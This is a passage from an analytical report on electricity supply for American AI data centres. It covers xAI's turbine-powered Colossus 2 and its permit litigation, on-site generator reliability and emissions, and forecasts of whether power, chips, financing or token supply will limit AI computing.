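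ERCOT's new rules also let other large users volunteer to have their demand reduced whenever nearby lines are full. Those that do can draw some power before the upgrades are complete. A site that generates some of its own electricity needs less transmission capacity, which makes a larger connection easier to get.

The cost of idle chips is a weak argument against flexibility, provided that the cuts stay as rare as the Duke study assumes. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, giving up 0.5% of a 1 GW site's computing costs about $43 million a year. But if flexibility allows the site to open a year earlier, it gains 200 times as much computing as it gives up in a year. Restarting interrupted work would add to the cost, but not nearly enough to outweigh that gain.

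Transmission limits are a stronger objection. Norris and colleagues treated each region as if power could flow freely within it, but the lines to one town can be full on an ordinary afternoon while the region has plenty of power to spare. A site there might have to reduce its demand far more often than the regional figures suggest, and a developer cannot know how often until ERCOT has studied that location. The estimate also assumes that enough power plants are available in every hour, although some break down.

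The spare capacity is also limited. The Duke estimate for ERCOT at 0.5% is about 10 GW, roughly three times the capacity of the data centres now operating in Texas but only 5% of the 205 GW that qualified for Batch Zero.

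## Colossus 2: a data centre with its own power plant

Developers that cannot wait for the grid can generate electricity on their own side of the meter, known as behind-the-meter power. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, did this at Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the site started operating in January 2026. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional utility, did not announce the grid connection until the end of November, and in the meantime the site relied largely on gas turbines.

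### Turbines across the state line

xAI had already tried this at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, describe how it built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in four months, using rented turbines and engines that arrived on trucks. For Colossus 2 it picked a site a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border. In July 2025 an affiliate bought a former power-company site on the other side, in Southaven, and put the turbines there. As Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, point out, this moved the air permit from a Tennessee county to Mississippi.

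According to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, the state's environmental regulator sent xAI's subsidiary a letter on 29 July 2025 accepting that turbines were "mobile sources", exempt from permits for stationary plants, if they stayed on trailers and left within twelve months. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue* alleges that installation began three days later. By July 2026 there were 69 temporary turbines.

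On 10 March 2026 the state's permit board voted unanimously for a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Stribling reports in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* that residents feared more noise and pollution. According to Mississippi Today's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with dread*, the regulator gave five days' notice of the hearing, held three hours' drive from Southaven on the morning of a primary election. Some residents have since proposed a class action over the noise. xAI says that its permit goes beyond the legal requirements and that local air quality meets federal standards.

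The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April. Its complaint listed at least 27 turbines without permits, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because the American military uses a version of Grok, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Judge Debra Brown denied that request on 19 October and xAI's own request for dismissal on 30 October. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) explains that the judge did not consider the turbines mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, and that the regulator's letter did not bind the court. The case is still open.

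xAI agreed with the state to start removing the temporary turbines on 18 August 2026. Some may run up to five months past their original deadline (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). The last are due to be removed by July 2027. In November Mississippi upheld the permit for the permanent plant, which the NAACP and other groups had appealed.

### How big Colossus 2 is

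Published figures for Colossus 2 differ partly because they measure different things. When the data centre opened, Musk spoke of 1 GW, but satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW, according to *Spam и Gun Range*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

| Date | Capacity | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | about 350 MW | Computing that the visible cooling could support |
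| April 2026 | at least 495 MW | Temporary turbines, according to the NAACP |
| September 2026 | about 946 MW | Power capacity of the site, according to Epoch AI |
| Late November 2026 | more than 1.2 GW | Data centre, according to Skidmore |
| After two more buildings | 1.7 GW | Data centre, according to Skidmore |

A figure of 1.29 GW of IT power also circulated in September. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes it to Epoch AI. The figure covers the whole Memphis campus and apparently includes Colossus 1.

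Epoch AI put Colossus 2's computing capacity in early November at about 1.11 million H100 equivalents, according to iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). A GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so this equals roughly 440,000 chips of that generation. At 2.08 kW each, they would need 0.9 GW of IT power. Musk claimed 550,000 working GPUs in September, which would need over 1.1 GW.

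Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* counts 89 turbines with a combined capacity of about 2.5 GW, but the state will let SpaceX keep only about 1.24 GW of this after the temporary turbines are removed. The site's long-term power supply therefore depends heavily on the grid connection, which Musk says will provide almost 1 GW. TVA has not confirmed this, and its last approval on record was for an unspecified amount above 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

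### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Most on-site plants burn natural gas. In a gas turbine, hot gas from burning fuel spins a shaft connected to a generator. Some gas turbines, called aeroderivatives, are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. A combined-cycle plant uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Piston engines work like car engines but are much larger. A fuel cell produces electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

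Pandey and colleagues' figures from December 2025 compare these options. The efficiencies are derived from their data, except the one for engines, which comes from a gas contract discussed below.

| Generator | One unit | Delivery time | Installation | Efficiency | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | weeks | 33–40% | $1,500–1,800 |
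| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | weeks to 10 months | about 40% | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cells | 0.325 MW | not given | weeks | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 |
| Large combined-cycle plant | hundreds of MW | several years | 24–30 months | over 60% | not given |

The most efficient plants take the longest to build, so a developer who needs power quickly burns more gas. A plant with 35% efficiency needs about 70% more gas per kilowatt-hour than one with 60%. Aeroderivative turbines and piston engines can reach full output within about ten minutes, which makes them useful as backup once the site is connected to the grid.

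Developers often take whatever generators they can get. For a 200 MW plant at one of Meta's sites in Ohio, the energy company Williams combined 15 turbines of three models with 15 piston engines, although matching machines would have been easier to maintain.

### Spare generators

A site without a grid needs spare generators because machines break down and need servicing. The probability that too few are working is

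$$P(\text{shortfall}) = \sum_{k=n-m+1}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

where $n$ is the number of generators installed, $m$ is the number needed, and $q$ is the share of the time each one is out of service.

Take a data centre that needs 200 MW in total. It must have seven turbines of 30 MW running, or 19 engines of 11 MW. Pandey and colleagues suggest installing nine turbines or 26 engines. If each machine is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others, the results are:

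| Generators | Capacity | Hours per year with too little power |
|---|---|---|
| 9 turbines | 270 MW | 73 |
| 10 turbines | 300 MW | 9 |
| 11 turbines | 330 MW | 1 |
| 24 engines | 264 MW | 8 |
| 26 engines | 286 MW | 0.2 |

The American grid is available 99.93% of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. Smaller generating units need less spare capacity for the same reliability, because losing one removes less power. For example, 24 engines are slightly more reliable than ten turbines, despite having 36 MW less total capacity. This calculation is optimistic, however, because a break in the gas supply would stop every machine at once.

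OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power, or 64% more. Most of the difference is for cooling in hot weather, and spare capacity accounts for only 10 to 17%. The site needs about 540 engines. If each runs 8,000 hours a year and needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, technicians will have to service about 40 engines a week.

Training can tolerate more interruptions than serving customers does, since large clusters often stop for other reasons. xAI therefore built Colossus without the usual diesel backup and could spend less on spare turbines. The grid can later provide the higher reliability that paying users expect.

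### Why training makes power demand swing

During a synchronised training run, all the GPUs do arithmetic and then exchange results in step. They draw much less power while waiting for data, so the whole site's demand can fall and rise again within a second.

If 100,000 GPUs each vary their power draw by 500 watts at the same time, the total swings by 50 MW. If they varied independently, the fluctuations would mostly cancel out and leave about 0.16 MW, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

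The rotating parts of a power plant absorb part of a swing. When demand suddenly rises by $\Delta P$, they slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls at a rate of

$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency (60 Hz in the United States), $S$ is the capacity of the running generators, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotating parts could supply full output. With an assumed $H$ of 4 seconds, a surge of 20 MW lowers the frequency of a 200 MW plant by 0.75 Hz per second. On a grid with 91 GW of similar generators, the same surge lowers it by less than 0.002 Hz per second. If the frequency moves too far, safety equipment disconnects the generators or the load.

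At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Holbrook and colleagues report that these swings twisted the turbines' shafts back and forth and shortened their lives. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries.

A battery charges when demand dips and discharges when it peaks, so the turbines can keep their output close to the average. Smoothing takes little stored energy (20 MW for half a second is 2.8 kWh), but the battery has to deliver that power almost instantly. Heavy flywheels can do the same job for 5 to 30 seconds. Bloom Energy, the main maker of fuel cells for data centres, uses supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it very quickly. At Bloom's usual ratio, according to Holbrook and colleagues, a 2.45 GW plant would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

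Software can also reduce the swings in power use by giving idle GPUs dummy calculations, but this wastes electricity. If chips wait for a fifth of each step and draw 40% of full power while waiting, filling the gaps raises their energy use by about 14%. Overlapping communication with useful arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for V3, should smooth demand without this waste, because fewer chips are waiting at any moment.

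Batteries cannot easily replace everything that rotating machines do. In a short circuit, a turbine or engine delivers five to ten times its normal current, and this surge trips the breaker. The electronics in batteries and fuel cells limit the current to about 1.2 to 2 times normal, which may be too little for an ordinary breaker to detect. A site that runs only on these sources needs extra equipment, such as synchronous condensers, which are large rotating machines that burn no fuel.

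### Air permits and gas supply

American regulators judge a plant by its potential emissions, meaning what it would emit if it ran at full power all year. For nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, this is

$$\text{tons per year} = \frac{\text{MW} \times 1{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times \text{grams per kWh}}{907{,}185}$$

where the last number is the weight of an American ton in grams. A plant of 250 MW that emits 0.10 grams per kWh would emit 241 tons a year. Simple turbine plants that reach 250 tons need a full review, with computer models of air quality, a period for public comment and the best available pollution controls. In Dallas and Houston, where the air already fails federal standards, the limit is 25 tons.

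The NAACP estimated that the 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons a year. This works out to 0.36 grams per kWh, three and a half times the rate in the example, which assumes pollution controls. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a later estimate of more than 5,000 tons. At the same emissions per turbine, that would take about 79 turbines, so it probably refers to the larger fleet. Both estimates come from the opponents, and the court has not ruled on them.

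Power swings make it harder to comply with permits, because the low-emission burners in modern turbines work properly only above about half of full output. When a training run pauses and output falls below that level, emissions rise sharply.

Developers can avoid some of these problems with fuel cells, which emit far less pollution, although they do emit carbon dioxide. In January 2026, before the governor's pause on permits, the Texas environmental regulator approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a fee of $900.

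Project Jupiter, Oracle's site for OpenAI in New Mexico, still had permit problems after switching to fuel cells. The developer first applied for two turbine plants that would each stay just below the 250-ton limit, one of them at 248.9 tons. The regulator did not think it could enforce limits so close to the threshold. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which cut the expected nitrogen oxides by about 92%. In August the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit procedure.

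Project Jupiter is also waiting for gas. Its pipeline was due to open in August 2026, but the operator had not received approval for the route by then. The opening is now planned for February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect gas in April or May at the earliest.

The developer of a campus in Texas contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of piston engines. At this rate, which implies an efficiency of about 40%, a 1 GW plant needs 200 million cubic feet a day. The campus's air permit application is for 5.23 GW, about seven times what this contract can supply.

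A pipeline close to a site is of little use if other customers have already reserved its capacity. An operator needs a firm contract, because suppliers can interrupt deliveries under cheaper contracts when gas is short. New pipelines are quickest to build inside Texas, where developers need approval mainly from one state agency. One company has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, which is small compared with the cost of a gigawatt site. However, a private company cannot force landowners to sell, so one refusal can require a new route.

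### Orders and working plants

OpenAI was about to start using the Shackelford County site in September 2026. Several other developers have ordered plants of similar size:

| Developer | Project | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shackelford County, Texas | 2.3 GW of piston engines |
| OpenAI | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW of fuel cells |
| Anthropic | Texas campus, with Google's financial backing | more than 1.5 GW |
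| Google | Armstrong County, Texas | 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines |
| Google | Wyoming | 900 MW of fuel cells and more than 1 GW of turbines |
| Microsoft | Several projects, including 2.7 GW with Chevron | more than 5 GW |

Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count 75 GW of firm orders for equipment to power AI data centres on site, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. They expect only about 3 GW of American IT capacity to be powered this way by the end of the year, though elsewhere in the same article they describe 3 GW as already running. Colossus 2 would account for perhaps a third of that 3 GW.

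The two totals are not directly comparable, because one measures generators and the other measures computing equipment. At the Shackelford site's ratio, 75 GW of generators could power about 46 GW of computing equipment, 15 times the capacity expected to be working by the end of 2026. Both totals come from data that SemiAnalysis sells. Manufacturers' plans suggest that delivery will take years. GE Vernova intends to make 24 GW of gas turbines a year, and Siemens Energy more than 30 GW by 2028 to 2030, but these turbines have to supply utilities worldwide as well as data centres. INNIO, which makes the engines for Shackelford County, could produce 3.5 GW in 2025.

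Some of the orders may never lead to working data centres. Buyers have already resold turbines after their own projects failed, and others reserved turbines without having a site. Financing is another obstacle, because lenders want a customer with a long contract, the customer wants a credible opening date, and the developer cannot offer that date until it has money for equipment deposits.

### What an earlier start is worth

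An on-site plant typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The equipment prices in the table above roughly support this figure. With 1.64 GW of generators for each gigawatt of IT power, as in Shackelford County, engines would cost $2.8 to $3.3 billion and fuel cells $4.9 to $6.6 billion, before batteries and pipelines. A $5 billion plant would add about 13% to the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to build a gigawatt site.

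Whether this pays depends on how much earlier the site can open and what its computing is worth:

| Value of 1 GW for a year | Basis | Head start that covers $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion | Cost of owning and running the site | 7 months |
| $10–15 billion | Rent for the computing | 4–6 months |
| $50 billion | Anthropic's revenue at its highest | 5 weeks |
| $100 billion | Highest revenue, according to Holbrook and colleagues | 18 days |

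The last two rows overstate the benefit for most developers, because they count all the chips' earnings as a return on the power plant. A developer that knew it had to wait could also delay buying its chips and get newer ones. But even at rental prices, a plant that lets a site open a year early earns at least twice its cost, before fuel.

A rough estimate suggests that Colossus 2's turbines had paid for themselves, or nearly so, before the site got its large grid connection. If the site's capacity rose steadily from 350 MW in January to 946 MW in early September, it had used about 0.43 gigawatt-years by then. At rental prices for computing, that is worth $4.3 to $6.5 billion, roughly the cost of a 1 GW plant, although part of the power went to cooling.

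Possible fines make little difference to this. The NAACP is asking for fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for a whole year, xAI would owe $1.2 billion. An order to switch the turbines off could cost more, because the chips would stand idle. By the end of October, the judge had not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

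A plant that never connects to the grid makes less economic sense. Its power usually costs more than grid power because the owner has to pay for spare machines, and the benefit of starting early stops growing once the grid could have supplied the site.

### Shortages of turbines and workers

Developers that generate power on site avoid the wait for a grid connection but have to wait for equipment. In December 2025 the three largest turbine makers were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. By September 2026 the earliest open slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The Vanguard USA cites a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US that also puts the wait for some large turbines at more than five years. A developer that orders one now might get grid power before the turbine arrives.

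Turbine production is hard to expand because the blades have to withstand extreme heat and stress. Only four Western companies make most of them, and they also supply aircraft manufacturers. Turbine makers are also cautious about expanding because demand has collapsed twice in the past 25 years after they increased production. Buyers who can't wait pay for someone else's place in the queue. One paid 16% above the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. SpaceX has started making its own turbine blades.

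This is why developers are turning to piston engines, which need fewer rare metals and attract less competition from utilities. Caterpillar is almost tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO plans to reach about 10 GW a year by 2030. Transformers and switchgear could still delay these projects, since a power plant needs much of the same electrical equipment as the data centre beside it.

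An on-site power plant also needs many of the same workers as the data centre. SemiAnalysis expects American data-centre construction to be 288,000 workers short in 2027, and electricians are the largest trade on these sites. Building a plant with piston engines draws directly on the same pool of electricians. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers to assemble their steam equipment, but the United States has only 10,200 of them, and official forecasts show the number falling. Fuel cells need neither boilermakers nor specialist pipe welders, which may justify their higher price where labour limits construction more than money does.

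## The Epoch and EPRI forecasts: whether electricity runs short before chips or money

Developers pay for their own power plants because they expect to need much more electricity than the grid can deliver in time. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) projects how much power the largest single training run and all AI data centres in the United States would need. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the power industry, wrote it with Epoch AI. The projections describe what developers would use if past trends continued, but they don't model what power plants and grids can supply, so they can't show whether electricity will run short before chips or money.

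### From training FLOP to gigawatts

EPRI and Epoch AI hold utilisation constant, at a typical 30 to 40%. Power then depends on the other factors that determine training FLOP:

$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in training FLOP}}{\text{growth in run length} \times \text{growth in FLOP per joule}}$$

If training FLOP grow fourfold each year while runs become 26% longer and chips 40% more efficient, power grows by a factor of $4/(1.26 \times 1.4) = 2.27$ a year. Observed power grew about 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and about two years later xAI trained Grok 3 at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

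| Annual growth | In the past | In the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 times |
| Run length | 25–50% | 10–20% |
| FLOP per joule | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2 times | 2.2–2.9 times |

Training power is forecast to grow faster than in the past, mainly because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Many recent runs took about 100 days. If their length kept growing by 26% a year, they would reach 400 days in six years. A run longer than 14 or 15 months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods, and competition pushes developers towards much shorter runs.

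The lower efficiency figure, 33%, is the average of two estimates: 40% a year for nine widely used AI chips and 26% for a larger set of GPUs. The higher figure adds a doubling of efficiency from the move to 8-bit numbers, spread over five years. If most frontier runs already use 8 bits, as Epoch AI now believes, developers have already made most of that gain. With efficiency growing at 33% and run length at 15%, power would have to grow 2.7-fold a year.

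EPRI and Epoch AI project that the largest training run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, up from about 100 MW in early 2025. They consider the upper end harder to achieve.

They also warn that the growth rates influence one another. A developer with more efficient chips may train a larger model instead of using less electricity. Better algorithms have had this effect for a decade. They have cut the FLOP needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but training FLOP has kept growing. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced big increases in AI investment.

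EPRI and Epoch AI start from total AI power of 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and apply several growth rates. Installed NVIDIA computing was growing 2.3-fold a year. After efficiency gains of 40%, that means 64% more power each year and 60 GW in the United States by 2030. If the cloud companies' investment keeps growing at its 2025 rate of about 40%, the result is 50 GW. Bloomberg Intelligence expected investment to grow by only 5% a year, which gives 30 GW. The widely quoted figure of "more than 50 GW" therefore depends on several more years of very fast growth in spending.

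The two forecasts are only partly consistent. In 2025 the largest run used about 1% of the world's AI power. If AI power reaches 100 GW worldwide in 2030, a 4 GW run would use 4% of it and a 16 GW run 16%, which would leave much less for customers, experiments and other developers' runs.

### What has been built since

At the forecast's growth rates, the largest training run would use 0.37 to 0.59 GW by September 2026. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the Colossus 2 site at about 0.95 GW that month, but a developer may use only part of a site to train its largest model.

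In the same month, Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, near the lower end of the forecast for training runs. At that rate, starting from 0.95 GW, the largest site would have about 2.9 GW at the start of 2028 and 15 GW at the start of 2030. But only one developer has to find enough electricity to set a record, and the others may still be waiting for theirs.

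Total capacity has moved further from the forecast. Epoch AI later estimated that all AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, three times the starting point in *Scaling Intelligence*. It multiplied the rated power of each chip by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling. This gives 1,750 watts for an H100, which is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI used 1,500 watts in the joint forecast, so the higher overhead explains only a small part of the gap. The later estimate also covers sales to the end of 2025, while the older figure relied on data from 2024 and early 2025.

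The 30 GW estimate is based on chips sold, so it would include a GPU sitting in a warehouse because its owner has no electricity for it. It is good evidence that chip production has grown quickly, but weak evidence that power supply has kept up.

OpenAI's Stargate programme shows the difference between planned and working capacity. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI listed 200 MW planned for the Abilene campus in 2025 and 1.2 GW in 2026. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, 0.3 GW was operating there. Abilene had met its first target but needed another 0.9 GW in eight months to meet the second. Epoch AI also reported that six more American sites were under construction, and it expected the programme to exceed 9 GW by 2029. To grow from 0.3 to 9 GW by the end of that year, capacity would have to increase about 2.5-fold a year.

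The share of capacity that is late depends on which projects a forecaster counts. Suppose companies announce 20 GW for a given year, begin building 8 GW and finish 5 GW on time. Then 75% of the announced capacity is late or missing, but only 38% of the capacity under construction. Rystad Energy estimates that nearly a third will be late in 2027 and 2028, excluding projects it considers unlikely. A missing transformer, too few electricians or a late delivery of chips can all delay construction, so forecasters could agree on a figure without establishing that electricity was the cause. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons rather than because of a shortage.

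### The case that electricity binds first

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It focuses on speed-to-power, the time a site waits for electricity. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait is up to seven years. According to CSIS, developers care much more about this wait than about land or the price of power, and even chips are a secondary concern because the largest cloud companies cannot power the chips they already have.

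CSIS attributes the shortage to the kind of plants the country has built since 2010. Generating capacity rose by 172 GW to 1,318 GW, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may not be available when demand peaks. PJM, the grid operator, counts only part of each plant's capacity towards reliability: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Applying these shares to the whole country, CSIS finds that effective capacity has stagnated and may have fallen.

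The same shares give a rough idea of how tight supply could become. The 30 GW of solar and 5 GW of wind power that the United States added in 2024 count as about 5.6 GW. Official data show nearly 30 GW of new gas plants due by 2030, or perhaps 4.7 GW a year. Together these would add about 10 GW a year, while AI alone would need 9 GW a year to grow from 5 to 50 GW by 2030. Factories and electric cars also need more power, and old coal plants will close. Batteries would help, and CSIS cites a wider survey that found more than 70 GW of gas projects in development, but it notes that a new plant without a turbine on order is unlikely to run before 2030.

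In 2025, Anthropic called for 50 GW of power for American AI by 2028. At the growth rates of 64 to 70% in *Scaling Intelligence*, the country would have 22 to 25 GW by then. Anthropic also expected a frontier training run to need 5 GW by 2027, growth that EPRI and Epoch AI describe as much faster than the historical trend. Anthropic would benefit from faster permits and connections, so it had a reason to choose a high number. But if American data centres had half of the 30 GW that Epoch AI later estimated, growth of about 50% a year would bring them to 50 GW by the end of 2028.

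The electricity shortage is not worldwide. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured Chinese AI centres and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Goldman Sachs, by contrast, warned that the American grid could severely limit the industry's growth. DeepSeek had trouble getting advanced chips, so in China chips probably run short before electricity.

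### The case that developers can buy their way out

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), four researchers at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Electricity is a small share of the total cost of AI computing, so developers can afford power sources too expensive for most other customers.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. A site with 1 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 uses 12.3 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs $740 million, or about 9% of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for owning and running the site. If the electricity price tripled, the total cost would rise by only 17%. An AI developer would pay the higher price rather than leave its chips idle, though the same increase would force an aluminium smelter to close.

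CSIS agrees with Epoch AI that developers will pay more to get power sooner. It cites xAI, which accepted much higher costs by renting turbines in Memphis. Epoch AI sees such spending as a way round the bottleneck. The two organisations disagree about how much additional power money can buy within two or three years.

Some evidence favours Epoch AI. Epoch found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less, and that on-site power plants can pay for themselves within months if they allow a data centre to open earlier. Power companies have also expanded quickly before, adding more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The rise of AI* concludes that the United States is technically able to produce the gas and build the pipelines and plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.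 According to Epoch AI, AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning.

CSIS's claim that there is effectively no spare capacity is also too strong for data centres that can cut their demand for a few hours a year, as the Duke University researchers showed. But higher prices do not immediately produce more turbines. If every factory is full until 2030, a developer that pays more mostly takes a turbine from another buyer, which adds nothing to the total supply. Piston engines, fuel cells and batteries can add to it, but only as fast as their makers expand production.

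### Chips and memory

Prices show that computing is scarce, but not which input is in short supply. For example, Dylan Patel has raised his estimate of the rent for a gigawatt of computing. Rents could rise because chips are scarce, because powered sites are scarce, or because customers are willing to pay more.

The rental price of old chips would be a better test. A B200 can produce about three times as many tokens per megawatt as an H100, so an operator with plenty of new chips but no spare electricity should replace its H100s, and the rental price of H100s should fall. If new chips are the scarcer input, operators will keep their H100s running and the rental price should stay steady. Rising rental prices for old chips would be evidence against electricity being the main limit, although demand can grow fast enough to raise the price of both.

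In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh compares Anthropic's revenue, which has grown about tenfold a year, with the computing available to the leading developers, which has roughly tripled each year. If both trends continued, Anthropic's revenue per unit of computing would have to grow 3.3-fold each year. He stresses that this is not guaranteed, because reaching $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027 would depend on what the models can do.

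Memory chips could also run short, since newer systems need more memory. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB, compared with 13.4 TB for a GB200 rack. If memory makers cannot keep up, a developer with a new power plant will still have to wait for chips.

### Whether the money runs out

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information combines this with a McKinsey projection of up to 156 GW of data-centre demand by 2030 to estimate a total cost of nearly $7 trillion, and calls capital the primary bottleneck. The article introduces a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out computing and have to finance large numbers of chips, so a shortage of capital affects them more than it would Google or Microsoft.

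Aggregate capital spending was still rising in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter and close to Epoch AI's projection of $155.1 billion. At the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power that Epoch AI gives for construction, one quarter's spending could pay for at most 4.1 GW.

Anthropic is a harder test because it could not pay for its plans from its own income. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of investment in American computing, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with these plans, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

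Most of the debt pays for chips. A company set up for the purpose can borrow $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom supplies the systems and has to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it does not. Part of this difference is because lenders with Broadcom's support also get their money back first.

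Five other projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Google offers similar support for these projects in case Fluidstack, which rents the buildings and provides them to Anthropic, fails to pay. Using several developers let Anthropic combine sites of 168 to 430 MW that already had permits and large power connections. Lenders were willing, but sites with power were scarce enough to affect how Anthropic spent the money.

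Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for a fast-growing developer backed by wealthy suppliers, but the next planned expansions are much larger. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 GW of computing by 2028, which would cost up to about $700 billion at the price of Anthropic's chips. Lenders may become more cautious if a large share of that sum depends on the same few companies.

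Investors may also slow their spending while they still have money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will build in smaller steps, checking whether each generation of products earns enough before committing to the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors will also wait longer to see those earnings.

### Token demand against supply

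In late March 2026, some heavy Claude users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic had told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at peak times. This suggested that Anthropic was short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assesses whether there is a worldwide shortage by comparing the number of tokens existing chips could generate with the number people want.

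The supply estimate starts by supposing that all GB200 and GB300 systems sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, an open model. These systems provide about 40% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI applies the roofline rule to each request and then corrects the result using 111 tests from InferenceX. The tests imply that the chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.

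For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a GB200 rack can generate about 400,000 output tokens per second. The 27,000 racks sold would therefore produce almost 11 billion, and GB300 systems bring the total to about 20 billion. Longer prompts reduce it sharply:

| Prompt length | Possible supply, output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
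| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. One of its methods assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple. There was therefore plenty of capacity for short requests, but possibly too little for programming agents, which often work with long prompts.

Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. Starting from the highest demand estimate, demand would overtake supply after about 18 months for 8,000-token prompts and after less than five months for 25,000-token prompts. These dates are very uncertain because much of today's traffic may go to models smaller than Kimi K2.6, published token counts usually mix prompts with answers, and a price rise would reduce demand or move users to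 cheaper models.

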